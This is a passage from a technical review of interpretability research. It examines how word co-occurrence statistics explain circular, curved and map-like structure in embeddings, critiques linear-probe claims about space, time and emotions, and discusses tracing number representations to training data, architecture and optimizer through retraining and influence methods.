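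Last digits can be partly recovered from which words occur together, though not from frequencies. Fu and colleagues got a κ of 29.3% with word2vec and 27.1% with vectors built from PPMI, a standard measure of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance.

### From pair counts to vectors

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how counts of word pairs alone can produce circles, curves and maps. The theory concerns static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector.

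Let P_ij be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of i and j, and let P_i be the overall probability of word i. If the words occurred independently, P_ij would equal P_i·P_j. The normalized excess is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)) ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

It is zero for unrelated words, positive for words that attract each other, and always between −2 and 2.

Word2vec's training approximately makes the dot product of two word vectors match M_ij, as well as the number of dimensions allows. The solution comes from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector φ is a list with one entry per word that M only rescales, so that Mφ = λφ. Each of the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues supplies one coordinate of every word's vector:

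w_i = (√|λ_1|·φ_1(i), √|λ_2|·φ_2(i), …, √|λ_d|·φ_d(i))

Anyone can compute these vectors by counting word pairs and applying a standard matrix routine. Karkada and colleagues did this for the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, counting pairs up to 16 positions apart and giving closer pairs more weight.

### Why the months form a circle

In Wikipedia, the excess for two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year, and it falls off roughly exponentially. As a toy version, suppose it halves with every month of separation, measured the shorter way around the calendar. The row of M for January is then

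1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32, 1/64, 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2

The row for February is the same list shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front, and so on through December. Mathematicians call such a matrix *circulant*.

Number the months from m = 0 to 11 and write C(d) for the entry between months d apart. To see that waves are eigenvectors, multiply the matrix by a cosine that goes through k cycles a year:

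Σ_d C(d)·cos(2πk(m+d)/12) = λ_k·cos(2πkm/12), with λ_k = Σ_d C(d)·cos(2πkd/12)

The left-hand side also produces sine terms, but they cancel because the excess is the same d months ahead and d months back. The sine wave with k cycles has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs. For the toy matrix, the eigenvalues are:

| Cycles per year (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
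| Eigenvalue | 2.95 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.33 |

The eigenvector for k = 0 is the same for every month, and PCA subtracts it. The largest remaining eigenvalue belongs to the pair of waves with one cycle a year. The first two principal components of month m are therefore

0.575·(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12))

where 0.575 is √(2·1.98/12). These are twelve points on a circle, 30° apart and in calendar order. The waves with two cycles a year come next and bend the circle into a saddle, which earlier studies had also seen. Nothing in the procedure refers to a calendar. The circle follows from the fact that the excess depends only on the distance between months.

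The formula for λ_k also suggests how last digits could enter number embeddings. Waves of period 10 would get a large eigenvalue if numbers ten, twenty or thirty apart appeared together unusually often, as they might in price lists and tables. If the excess only shrank as numbers got farther apart, slow waves would dominate and period 10 would not stand out. For a linear probe to read every last digit, the period-10 pattern would have to hold for pairs like 17 and 27 as well as 10 and 20.

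### Curves for years and maps for places

Years don't wrap around, but with an exponential falloff the eigenvectors are still sines and cosines, though their frequencies don't fit a whole number of cycles into the range. The slowest wave rises over most of the period, and the next one goes down and then up. These two form an open loop when plotted against each other, and the faster waves add ripples. The Wikipedia vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, with kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles on the wars that the excess no longer depends only on the distance between years.

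This geometry also explains why a linear probe can read off a date. The probe computes a weighted sum of waves, which can approximate a straight line, as a Fourier series does. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced words on a range that wraps around, the squared error of the best probe on the first r components shrinks at least as fast as r^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the quantity. Halving this bound takes about twice as many components for a date (D = 1) and four times as many for a position on a map (D = 2).

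For the 48 contiguous US states, they assumed that the excess depends only on distance. The resulting eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, for example from one coast to the other. The leading components of vectors from Wikipedia, the text-embedding model EmbeddingGemma and the language model Gemma 2 2B look much the same. Gemma's vectors for months also form the predicted circle, and its vectors for years form the predicted curve.

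The match to Gemma is good but rests mostly on visual comparison, and the proofs cover only word embeddings. Some of Gemma's structure also comes from its tokenizer. Karkada and colleagues left out Gemma's first component for the states because it mainly distinguished names with two tokens, such as New York. Years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar vectors because Gemma tokenizes numbers digit by digit.

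Gemma can also use context to reduce a distortion in the circle of months, which no static embedding can do. In the Wikipedia vectors, May lies off the circle because the word "may" has other uses. Gemma has the same distortion when the prompt is only the month's name. When the prompt begins "The month of the year is", the distortion fades from layer to layer, so the network's computation refines a shape that the word statistics already supply.

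### Deleting the evidence

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on sentences that mention two months together. They set all 144 month-month entries of M to zero, as if the months occurred independently. With 1,000 dimensions for the 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the erased values.

The circular order of the months can also be recovered from how often they occur with other words. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, while "beach" occurs more with August. In a co-occurrence matrix of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, the months still formed a circle even with no month-month entries. The circle did not appear when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words.

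If N words vary with the seasons, the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to N, while erasing 144 entries changes the matrix by a fixed amount. With enough seasonal words, that change is too small to disturb the leading eigenvectors. The limited number of dimensions also matters, because vectors with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the erased zeros exactly, while vectors with fewer keep the broad pattern, which fills in the erased entries.

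Structure inherited from word statistics makes it hard to show that a model inferred something itself. Even if no sentence in the training text states how two items relate, their co-occurrence with thousands of other words may still imply it.

### Reading a map from place names

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) makes the best-known claim that language models contain a map. Gurnee and Tegmark gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, recorded the hidden vector at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes on these vectors. On held-out names, the probes for the largest model reached an R² of 0.91 for coordinates and 0.84 for year of death. They concluded that their results favored the view that language models learn grounded representations of the real world rather than only "superficial statistics",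 and wrote that the models have "basic ingredients of a world model".

Gurnee and Tegmark also raised a serious objection to their own result. Suppose a model only has a separate direction for each country. A latitude probe can then give each direction a weight equal to that country's latitude, which places every town at the center of its country. The map would come from the probe's training labels. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training data. Predictions for those countries were worse but still well above chance. The predicted locations tended to lie in the right direction from the average training location but not in the right place, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence for a learned map.

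They didn't test static embeddings on the same names. They dismissed earlier work with word embeddings because it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. One of the studies they discussed, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* by Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), found only limited geographic information in language models, with the largest models doing best. It suggested that models could learn this information from indirect co-occurrence.

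Barenholtz (2026) ran the baseline missing from Gurnee and Tegmark's study in *World Properties without World Models*. He used three sets of static embeddings (GloVe, word2vec and fastText), represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, and kept the original split into training and test names. R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with the 0.88 to 0.91 and 0.79 to 0.84 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported across the Llama 2 models.

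Fixed word associations explain about half the variance. Some of these associations have little to do with geography. For example, names of places farther east are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of places farther west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue".

Averaged word vectors can't distinguish one Springfield from another, so Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. The table covers the test names that have such a vector. Within-group correlation measures how well a probe orders places within their country, or people within their century. It is zero for a probe whose predictions depend only on the group.

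| | GloVe | Wikipedia2Vec articles | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R², latitude / longitude | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.89 / 0.90 |
| Correlation within countries | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.36 / 0.24 |
| Median error (km) | 3,480 | 2,448 | 1,192 | 758 |
| R², year of death | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Correlation within centuries | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
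| Median error (years) | 175 | 109 | 124 | 84 |

The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death, as measured by R². This is impressive for vectors that involve no processing of the name, but they have an advantage because the right person or place is already identified and their training used the links between Wikipedia articles, which human editors chose. Equal R² can also hide large differences, since Pythia's typical error on places is half that of the article vectors.

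### How much of the advantage is sorting by country?

Barenholtz argues that the language models' advantage comes mostly from sorting names into the right country or century. Always guessing the average location of a place's true country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, so R² barely measures how well a representation orders places within a country. All the representations do poorly at that.

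The within-century test is weaker than it looks because the Llama probe has a median error of 84 years. With an error that large, the probe could hardly order people who died in the same century, even if the vectors followed a slightly noisy timeline.

The within-country correlations also understate what Llama's vectors contain, because the probe mainly learned to tell countries apart. When Barenholtz removed everything that country membership could linearly predict and trained a new probe on the rest, the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the static vectors could predict lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama's vectors therefore contain a fair amount of information about where places lie within their countries, and most of it is not linearly available from the averaged word vectors. This is the best evidence in the reanalysis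 for something like a map, but groupings smaller than countries could still explain it, since a probe that recognizes US states would also order American towns fairly well.

In another test, Barenholtz held out whole continents. Every representation then did worse than always guessing the average. Llama's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and its median error in longitude was about 152° with the Americas held out.

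This failure is only weak evidence against a map. If the vectors encode location as waves, as in the theory of Karkada and colleagues, a sum of waves fitted to some continents can be badly wrong on the others. Even vectors that followed the true map exactly could fail this test. Holding out periods of history separated the representations better. R² was 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia but negative for GloVe, word2vec and the article vectors, so the language models' timeline extends a little beyond the periods used to fit the probe.

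### Pain and emotion

The same baseline applies to claims about inner states. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported a direction in 25 open-weight language models that separates descriptions of pain from controls. One pain sentence is "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", and the controls include fear, sadness and harmless bodily sensations. The direction is the average vector for pain sentences minus the average for controls, with the controls' main components removed.

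Barenholtz built the same direction from static embeddings of the same 200 sentences. On held-out sentences, it had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88 (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the 25 language models and 0.73 for the best simple keyword method. Static vectors did much worse at separating pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), while the direction in every language model could separate the two.

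Static vectors also reproduced the low cosine between the pain and fear directions, which had seemed to show that the pain direction was specific to pain. In the language models, this cosine averaged only 0.12, but the controls subtracted from pain include the fear sentences, which pushes the two directions apart. With neutral sentences as the comparison, the cosine rose to 0.58 in the language models, as Tagliabue and colleagues themselves report in a later version, and was between 0.54 and 0.61 for static embeddings.

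For emotions, the original work is *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), which studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They instructed Claude to write stories without ever naming the character's emotion, so that the resulting vectors would reflect the concept and not the word. They did not release the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories on 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same prompt and a different model.

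Static embeddings separated each emotion from the other eleven with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88, and identified the correct emotion out of twelve for 41% to 51% of the stories. Even the static vector for the emotion's name, used without any training stories, gave an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80. The ban on emotion words is a weak control because a story about a desperate man can avoid the word "desperate" and still mention his arrest and the loss of his job and wife. Barenholtz gives no language-model score on these stories, so we can't tell from this comparison how much Claude adds.

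### Artifact, trace of the world or working material

The Fourier peaks that come from number frequencies are an artifact if the question is whether a model understands digits. The circle of months and the rough map are not artifacts in this sense. Months that are close in the year occur together in text because the events people write about happen close together. Word statistics therefore reflect the world, though imprecisely, and vectors that reproduce them contain real information about it.

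Li and colleagues use Gurnee and Tegmark's map as an example of structure that may already have been in the data. They argue that co-occurrence counts contain a roughly linear model of geography, so finding one in a network doesn't establish that the network learned it. But a language model's input is a string of tokens, not a table of counts. Llama had to learn the counts during training, and in that ordinary sense it did learn geography. It is still unclear whether it stores a set of associations for each name or has a coordinate system that it can apply to any place.

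Inherited structure can also be useful to the network. For example, frozen number embeddings from a pretrained model helped GPT-2-small learn addition. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons in Llama-2-7B whose weights roughly align with the probes' directions. Fixing one neuron's activation at different values changed the decade that the model predicted for a song, a movie and a book. This shows that the model uses information about time, but the model could be using separate associations with each decade rather than a timeline.

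Neither reading has decisive evidence. Barenholtz's better explains most of the probes' accuracy, because static vectors recover so much of it. It would gain further support if the errors of probes on language models followed vocabulary, for instance if they tended to place Texas towns with Spanish names too close to Spain. Gurnee and Tegmark's reading is more plausible for the remaining precision within countries. It would gain support if probes still ordered neighboring towns correctly when people describe those towns in similar words, or if moving a place's representation along the latitude direction changed the model's answers about distances and routes to match.

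Some newer work still skips the comparison. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) find that text embeddings put presidential speeches and news in roughly chronological order, and take this as further support for grounded representations. For the news, they compare their time axis with one built from randomly chosen days. This rules out noise, but the axis could still be tracking which topics were in the news.

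The most direct test, suggested by Barenholtz, uses items whose described place or date differs from what their names would imply. For example, a prompt could describe an invented town with a Polish name as lying just north of Lyon. A model that can compute locations should place the town in France, while associations with its name would shift the placement toward Poland.

Word order provides another test, because averaging word vectors gives the same result for "the cup is left of the plate" and "the plate is left of the cup". *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic arrangements of objects instead of famous places. It reports that linear probes can decode the objects' positions, and that interventions on these representations provide evidence that the model uses them.

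## Tracing learned structure to data, architecture and optimizer

Static embeddings show how much structure word statistics can produce, but not which statistics a particular network used. To find out, Fu and colleagues alter the training data or the network, retrain from random weights, and measure how the number embeddings change. They call this method *structure attribution* when the change is to the data. In their models, the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after every change to the data. How well a probe could read the last digit depended on several kinds of context, as well as the architecture and the optimizer.

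### One change at a time

The reference model is their 12-layer transformer, trained with Muon on unaltered web text. For each experiment, they remove one property of the data and train a new model with the same architecture, optimizer and amount of text. They compute the Fourier spectrum of the new model's embeddings for 0 to 999 and the κ of a linear probe. If κ collapses without a property, that property was necessary for the digits to become readable, at least in this setting.

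To limit how numbers interact without changing the text, they split each sequence into segments that contain at most k numbers, placing each split midway between two numbers. Each token can use only earlier tokens in its own segment. With k = 1, no number can help predict another, even indirectly through the words between them, but the model can still learn that 17 and 27 appear near similar words.

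The experiment limits context by dividing each sequence of 1,024 tokens into windows of 64, 8, 4 or 2 tokens, which the model processes separately. With windows of 2, the model can learn only which token tends to follow which.

To break the link between numbers and text, they keep every word in place and replace the numbers with a sequence taken in order from other documents. A recipe that called for 350 degrees and 45 minutes might now call for 12 degrees and 13 minutes. The numbers still follow each other in a realistic order, but they are no longer related to the words around them.

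The most drastic change replaces every number token with an independent random draw from the number frequencies in the corpus. Round numbers stay common, but the surrounding text no longer helps predict which number appears.

| Training condition | What the model can still learn from | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | everything | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers in view | words and a few other numbers | 77.2% |
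| At most 2 numbers in view | words and one other number | 53.0% |
| At most 1 number in view | words only | 45.0% |
| Context of 64 tokens | nearby text | 72.0% |
| Context of 8 tokens | a phrase | 51.7% |
| Context of 4 tokens | a few neighbors | 47.4% |
| Context of 2 tokens | one neighbor | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped | the order of numbers, but not their link to words | 28.8% |
| Numbers resampled | frequencies only | chance |
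| word2vec | nearby words, static vectors | 29.3% |
| PPMI | nearby words, static vectors | 27.1% |

The peaks barely changed in any of these conditions, as expected if they come from how often people write each number. The probe scores show that the readable digits have several sources. Words alone give a κ of 45.0% and the order of numbers alone gives 28.8%, compared with 85.4% for the original text. These scores aren't shares of a total, because the sources overlap and κ isn't additive.

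A transformer given only one neighbor still does better than word2vec. English ordinals may be part of the reason, since "st" follows 21 and 31 while "nd" follows 22 and 32. Fu and colleagues did not test which word pairs matter.

### Scores for other remainders

With the original text, κ was 96.1% for the remainder mod 2 (odd versus even), 63.5% for mod 5 and 34.9% for mod 4. It was near chance for the moduli 3, 7 and 9, which share no factor with 10.

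The mod 5 score understates what a linear readout can recover. The last-digit probe is right for 86.9% of the numbers, and the last digit determines the remainder mod 5. Converting that probe's answers to remainders would therefore give a κ of at least 83.6%. The mod 5 probe does worse because it has to put numbers ending in 3 and 8 into one class, which is hard for a linear classifier if the two groups lie far apart.

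The mod 4 score, a κ of 34.9%, is little evidence that the model represents anything about mod 4 beyond parity, although Fu and colleagues call it nontrivial. A probe that detected only whether a number is odd or even would be right half the time by guessing between the two remaining residues, which gives a κ of 33%.

The power at each period and the probe's accuracy both rose smoothly during training. In small networks trained on modular arithmetic, by contrast, structure often appears suddenly after a long phase of memorization (*grokking*).

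### What else the changes alter

Each change to the data also removes something besides its target. Cutting sequences so that each segment contains one number also shortens the context, especially in passages full of numbers. The drop from 85.4% to 45.0% therefore combines the effect of losing other numbers with the effect of losing text. A control with equally short segments, cut without regard to where the numbers fall, would separate the two effects.

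Shortening the window also reduces the amount of training. A window of ℓ tokens contains only ℓ − 1 predictions from earlier tokens, so a model trained on windows of 2 tokens learns from about half as many predictions as the reference model.

Swapping the numbers can split long ones. The tokenizer stores 123456 as two tokens, 123 and 456, which a swap may put in different sentences. Some of the drop in κ could come from these split numbers rather than from the lost link between the numbers and the text.

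The number of training runs is another limit. The 30 probe fits behind each score all use the same trained network, so they measure the probe's uncertainty, not how much κ would change in a second training run. The Hugging Face collection that includes deqing's *convergent-llama-300M-muon-window-64* has ten items, which suggests one network for each of the ten data conditions. The gap between 45.0% and 40.6% could easily be noise from training, though the gap between 85.4% and 28.8% is much less likely to be.

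### Architecture and optimizer

Fu and colleagues also kept the text fixed and varied the network and its optimizer. Besides the transformer, the LSTM and Gated DeltaNet, they trained Mamba-2, another recurrent network with a linear memory update.

| Network | κ for the last digit, Muon | κ for the last digit, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
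| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |
| LSTM | not reported | about chance |

Muon helped two of the networks and slightly hurt the third, so neither optimizer is better in general. In the runs labeled "Muon", Muon updated only the weight matrices inside the layers, and AdamW still updated the embeddings. Any benefit to the embeddings must therefore have come indirectly, through what the other layers learned. The learning rates also differed, so the table compares two training recipes rather than two optimizers in isolation.

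Residual connections raised the LSTM's κ from chance to 85% for odd versus even and to 39% for the last digit. The condition number of the within-class scatter, cond(S_W), fell from 8,569 to 1,048, so the members of a class were spread more evenly across directions.

The experiment doesn't show why the connections help. They might give the embeddings a more direct training signal, or they might make the LSTM a better language model overall, which would improve its embeddings generally. Fu and colleagues match their networks by training text and roughly by size, but not by how well they predict text. Comparing networks at the same prediction loss would help decide between these explanations.

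### Larger pretrained models

The retrained networks are small by current standards, but the eight pretrained models that Fu and colleagues probed, most of them much larger, show the same pattern. Besides the last digit, remainders mod 2 and mod 5 were almost perfectly readable in all eight, with a κ of at least 98.4%. The other remainders varied much more:

| Model | Parameters | mod 3 | mod 4 | mod 7 | mod 9 |
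|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | −3.5% | 64.5% | −9.4% | −6.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 34.3% | 95.7% | −7.1% | −2.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | −10.4% | 77.6% | −12.8% | −8.7% |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.4% | 96.8% | 5.7% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 73.7% | 98.8% | −10.1% | −1.1% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7 billion | 48.5% | 84.0% | −8.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 99.8% | 82.0% | −10.2% | 10.5% |
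| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 98.8% | 98.4% | 84.4% | 92.0% |

Model size doesn't explain the whole table. Only the largest model has readable remainders mod 7, but Mamba-2.8B does far better on mod 3 than Falcon-Mamba-7B. The models also differ in training text, tokenizer, embedding width and age, and nobody has varied these one at a time at this scale.

Several of the mod 7 scores are well below chance. For GPT-2 XL, a κ of −12.8% corresponds to an accuracy of 3.3%, when guessing would give 14.3%. This is probably because the probe generalizes from numbers with similar embeddings, which tend to be close in value or share a last digit. Most of those numbers leave a different remainder mod 7.

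Fu and colleagues also probed numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens, using the hidden vector at the last token in a middle layer. The probes again recovered the last digit almost perfectly, and for the remainder mod 1,000, κ was 88% to 92% for the three Llama models. They describe this as a harder test because the last token alone doesn't determine the number, but that token always contains the last digit. Nine in ten numbers in this range also have six digits, so the Llama tokenizer puts their last three digits into the last token. If the test numbers were spread evenly over the range, a probe could reach about 90% on mod 1,000 without any information from the earlier token.

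### Learning digits from addition

Readable digits can also come from training on data other than ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from random weights only on addition problems, with two random seeds for each optimizer.

In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, in tokens of three digits each. To add 437,285 and 216,940, the network first needs 285 + 940 = 1,225, so it writes 225 and carries 1. The next token is 437 + 216 + 1 = 654. In general, if a_i, b_i and c_i are matching tokens of the two numbers and their sum, and γ_i is the carry (0 or 1), then

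c_i = (a_i + b_i + γ_i) mod 1000

Every output token is therefore a remainder mod 1,000, even though the task is ordinary addition. These networks also use the same embeddings to read numbers and to score possible answers, so the need to wrap around at 1,000 affects the embeddings directly. With both optimizers, the networks developed sharp peaks and nearly perfect κ for mod 2, 5 and 10.

In the other version, both numbers and their sum were at most 999, so each was a single token. These sums never wrap around, so the same problems would be correct mod 1,000 or mod 1,111. The networks did not develop consistent structure. With Muon, the spectrum had peaks at frequencies unrelated to the last digit, and κ stayed near chance. With AdamW, one seed suddenly began to solve new problems after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, but the other never did.

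The two versions also differ in how much the network can memorize. Only 500,500 pairs have a sum of at most 999, and the network saw each about a thousand times. There are so many problems with up to nine digits that training practically never exhausts them. Fu and colleagues partly address this difference by training on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The network learned the structure when tokens held three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. However, a tokenizer with one token per six-digit number needs about a million tokens, so the network rarely sees each one. A cleaner test would compare training on single-token addition with and without wrapping around at 1,000, using the same number of problems in each case.

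The wraparound also doesn't explain why the peaks are at periods 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues argue that it raises Φ_1000, the power at period 1,000, and therefore the power at every period that divides 1,000. With 1,000 embeddings, however, Φ_1000 is the sum of the power at all frequencies above zero, so it is positive unless all the embeddings are identical. Every wave in the spectrum, including those at frequencies 1/1000 and 137/1000, completes a whole number of cycles in 1,000 steps and so has the same value at 225 and 1,225.

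Short periods may be easier to use. A wave of period 2 takes only two values at whole numbers, and these are far apart. A wave with 137 cycles in 1,000 steps takes 1,000 different positions on its circle, with neighboring positions only 0.36° apart.

### Does the Chinese Remainder Theorem explain base 16?

If the numeral system determines the periods, changing the base should change them. Fu and colleagues trained networks on six-digit addition in bases 10, 15 and 16. Probes classified numbers perfectly mod 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and mod 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the peaks were at arbitrary frequencies and the probes did no better than guessing.

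Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, the remainders for the factors determine the remainder for the product. For example, an odd number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 must end in 7. Addition mod 10 therefore splits into two independent problems, one mod 2 and one mod 5, and addition mod 15 splits into one mod 3 and one mod 5. Addition mod 16 has no such split because 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, and they conclude that training does too little to favor learning smaller problems such as addition mod 2.

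The theorem is correct, but that conclusion doesn't follow from it. Parity works the same way in every even base, because the sum of an odd and an even number is odd. For example, 7 + 12 is 19, which leaves 3 when divided by 16, and 3 is odd. A network adding in base 16 can therefore use parity to rule out half of the possible answers, just as it can in base 10. But in base 16 it can't reconstruct the whole digit from separate problems with smaller moduli.

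The theorem also doesn't give the right periods if each token holds three digits. The relevant modulus in base 10 is then 1,000, which factors into 8 and 125, so the explanation, taken strictly, predicts structure for mod 8 and mod 125 rather than just mod 2 and mod 5.

Experiments on other tasks support the same conclusion. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find the largest number that divides two numbers. In base 2, the model learned to recognize divisibility by 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. It got equally many divisors right in bases 4 and 1,024, which are also powers of 2. In base 1,024, each digit is one of 1,024 unrelated symbols, so the model had to learn which symbols stand for even numbers. The model learned divisibility even though these bases have no coprime factorization, but this task rewards divisibility directly and addition doesn't.

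Networks trained directly on modular addition also learn waves when the modulus can't be split into coprime factors. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) trained a network with 512 neurons on a prime modulus that allows 11 distinct frequencies. Each neuron used one frequency, and together they covered all 11. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, trained networks on prime moduli, composite moduli and powers of 2 such as 64 and 256, and concluded that the modulus has little effect on what the networks learn. They call the shared method an "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem", but it combines several coarse clues about the answer and works for any modulus.

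In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for an idealized two-layer network. Under their assumptions, each neuron settles on a single frequency (or its equivalent in more general groups), whether or not the group splits into smaller ones. When they trained such a network on a group with 30 elements, some neurons learned the parity frequency. That group splits into coprime parts, so the experiment doesn't directly test base 16, but the theorem doesn't exclude parity in base 16.

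The base-16 result may need no special explanation. McCracken and colleagues find that networks with trainable embeddings use only a small number of frequencies, which grows with the logarithm of the modulus. A dozen frequencies picked at random out of hundreds would usually not include parity. If so, the surprising result is that networks in bases 10 and 15 consistently use the periods that divide the base.

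Testing more bases would help. If networks never learn the small remainders in bases 8, 9 and 25 but always do in bases 6, 12 and 14, coprime factors matter in some way, even if the current explanation is wrong. If the results vary from seed to seed, the base-16 result may be due to chance. Knowing how accurately each network added would also help, since one that never learned the task would not be expected to develop useful structure.

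### Tracing structure to single examples

Structure attribution links a representation to a property of the whole training set. The more common approach, *data attribution*, links a model's behavior to individual training examples. The most direct way to do this is to remove one example, retrain the model and record what changes. This would take one training run per example.

*Influence functions* estimate the result without retraining. Let L(z) be the loss on a training example z, L(z′) the loss on a test example z′, and ∇ the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the score as

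I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The product H⁻¹∇L(z) estimates, up to a factor of 1/n for n training examples, how the parameters would shift if z were removed. Its dot product with ∇L(z′) gives the estimated change in the loss on the test example z′, up to the same factor. A positive score means removing z would make the model worse at z′.

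The estimate works well for simple models. Suppose a model's only parameter is the average of 100 numbers, and we remove one that is 10 above the average. The formula predicts that the average falls by 10/100 = 0.100, and it actually falls by 10/99 = 0.101.

The calculation is much harder for large networks. For a model with 300 million parameters, H has 9 × 10¹⁶ entries, so researchers approximate it roughly. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that even the exact effect of removing one example depends heavily on the randomness of training, and that measuring it can miss the combined effect of a group of examples.

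Group effects matter a lot for number embeddings. Millions of documents contain round numbers, and removing any one of them would leave the peaks unchanged. *Data Shapley*, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2019, handles such redundancy better. It averages the effect of adding an example over all possible subsets S of the other examples:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S))

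V(S) is the performance of a model trained on S. If either of two identical documents is enough to teach a fact, removing one changes nothing, so the removal test gives both a score of zero. Data Shapley gives each half the credit. Computing it exactly requires training a model on every subset of the data, which means 2ⁿ models for n examples, so in practice researchers estimate it from a sample. Fu and colleagues needed only ten models for their data experiments because they had already decided which properties to test.

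Influence functions can also target internal features. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) defines them for any differentiable function of the parameters, not only the loss on a test example. The power at period 10 is such a function, so one could in principle rank documents by their contribution to it.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did something similar for *induction heads*, attention components that continue a repeated pattern, so that after "A B … A" they make "B" more likely. They replaced the test loss in the formula with a measure of how strongly a head does this, and used only the gradients for that head's parameters. To check the rankings of training samples, they retrained models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Ignoring the most influential samples (at most 10% of the total) made the heads appear later, and repeating those samples made them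 appear sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect. Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, such as XML code and strings of meaningless characters.

The heads eventually reached similar strength in all conditions, and they kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95% of the samples during the critical period. The influential samples therefore affected how fast the heads formed more than whether they formed. Chen and colleagues call the heads a collective property of the training data, and structure attribution is designed to find causes of this kind.

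A high influence score doesn't show which property of an example matters, since an influential sentence may share several features with the test case. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training one model on the full text and another on the same text without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test cases that only the first model got right, then checked whether three influence methods ranked the removed sentences highly. The top examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the pattern or fact, and the results varied with the method and the task.

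Choosing a more specific target may help. Sindlinger and colleagues report that *Concept Influence* (2026) found examples of a particular trait more directly by targeting an internal representation of the trait instead of the loss. For number embeddings, it would be promising to rank documents by their influence on the last-digit probe, look for what the top ones share, and then remove that property from the whole corpus and retrain. The ranking could suggest properties nobody had thought to test, such as ordinals or price lists, and retraining would show whether they matter.

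## Removing a decoded direction and attributing behavior to it

Retraining on altered text can show which data made the last digit readable, but not whether the finished network uses that digit. To test that, researchers remove the digit from the network's vectors and see which answers get worse. Such tests have found properties that probes read easily but that barely affect the output. They can also miss a property that matters or make an irrelevant one look important, so their results are weak evidence without controls.

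### Projecting a direction out

Let v be a direction of length 1, usually taken from a probe. The simplest ablation replaces each hidden vector h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v

Removing a direction v from a vector h sets h·v to zero and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Another version sets h·v to its average over many inputs. If h·v normally ranges from 8 to 12, setting it to zero moves every vector by at least 8, while setting it to an average of 10 moves none by more than 2. Both versions erase the differences between inputs along v.

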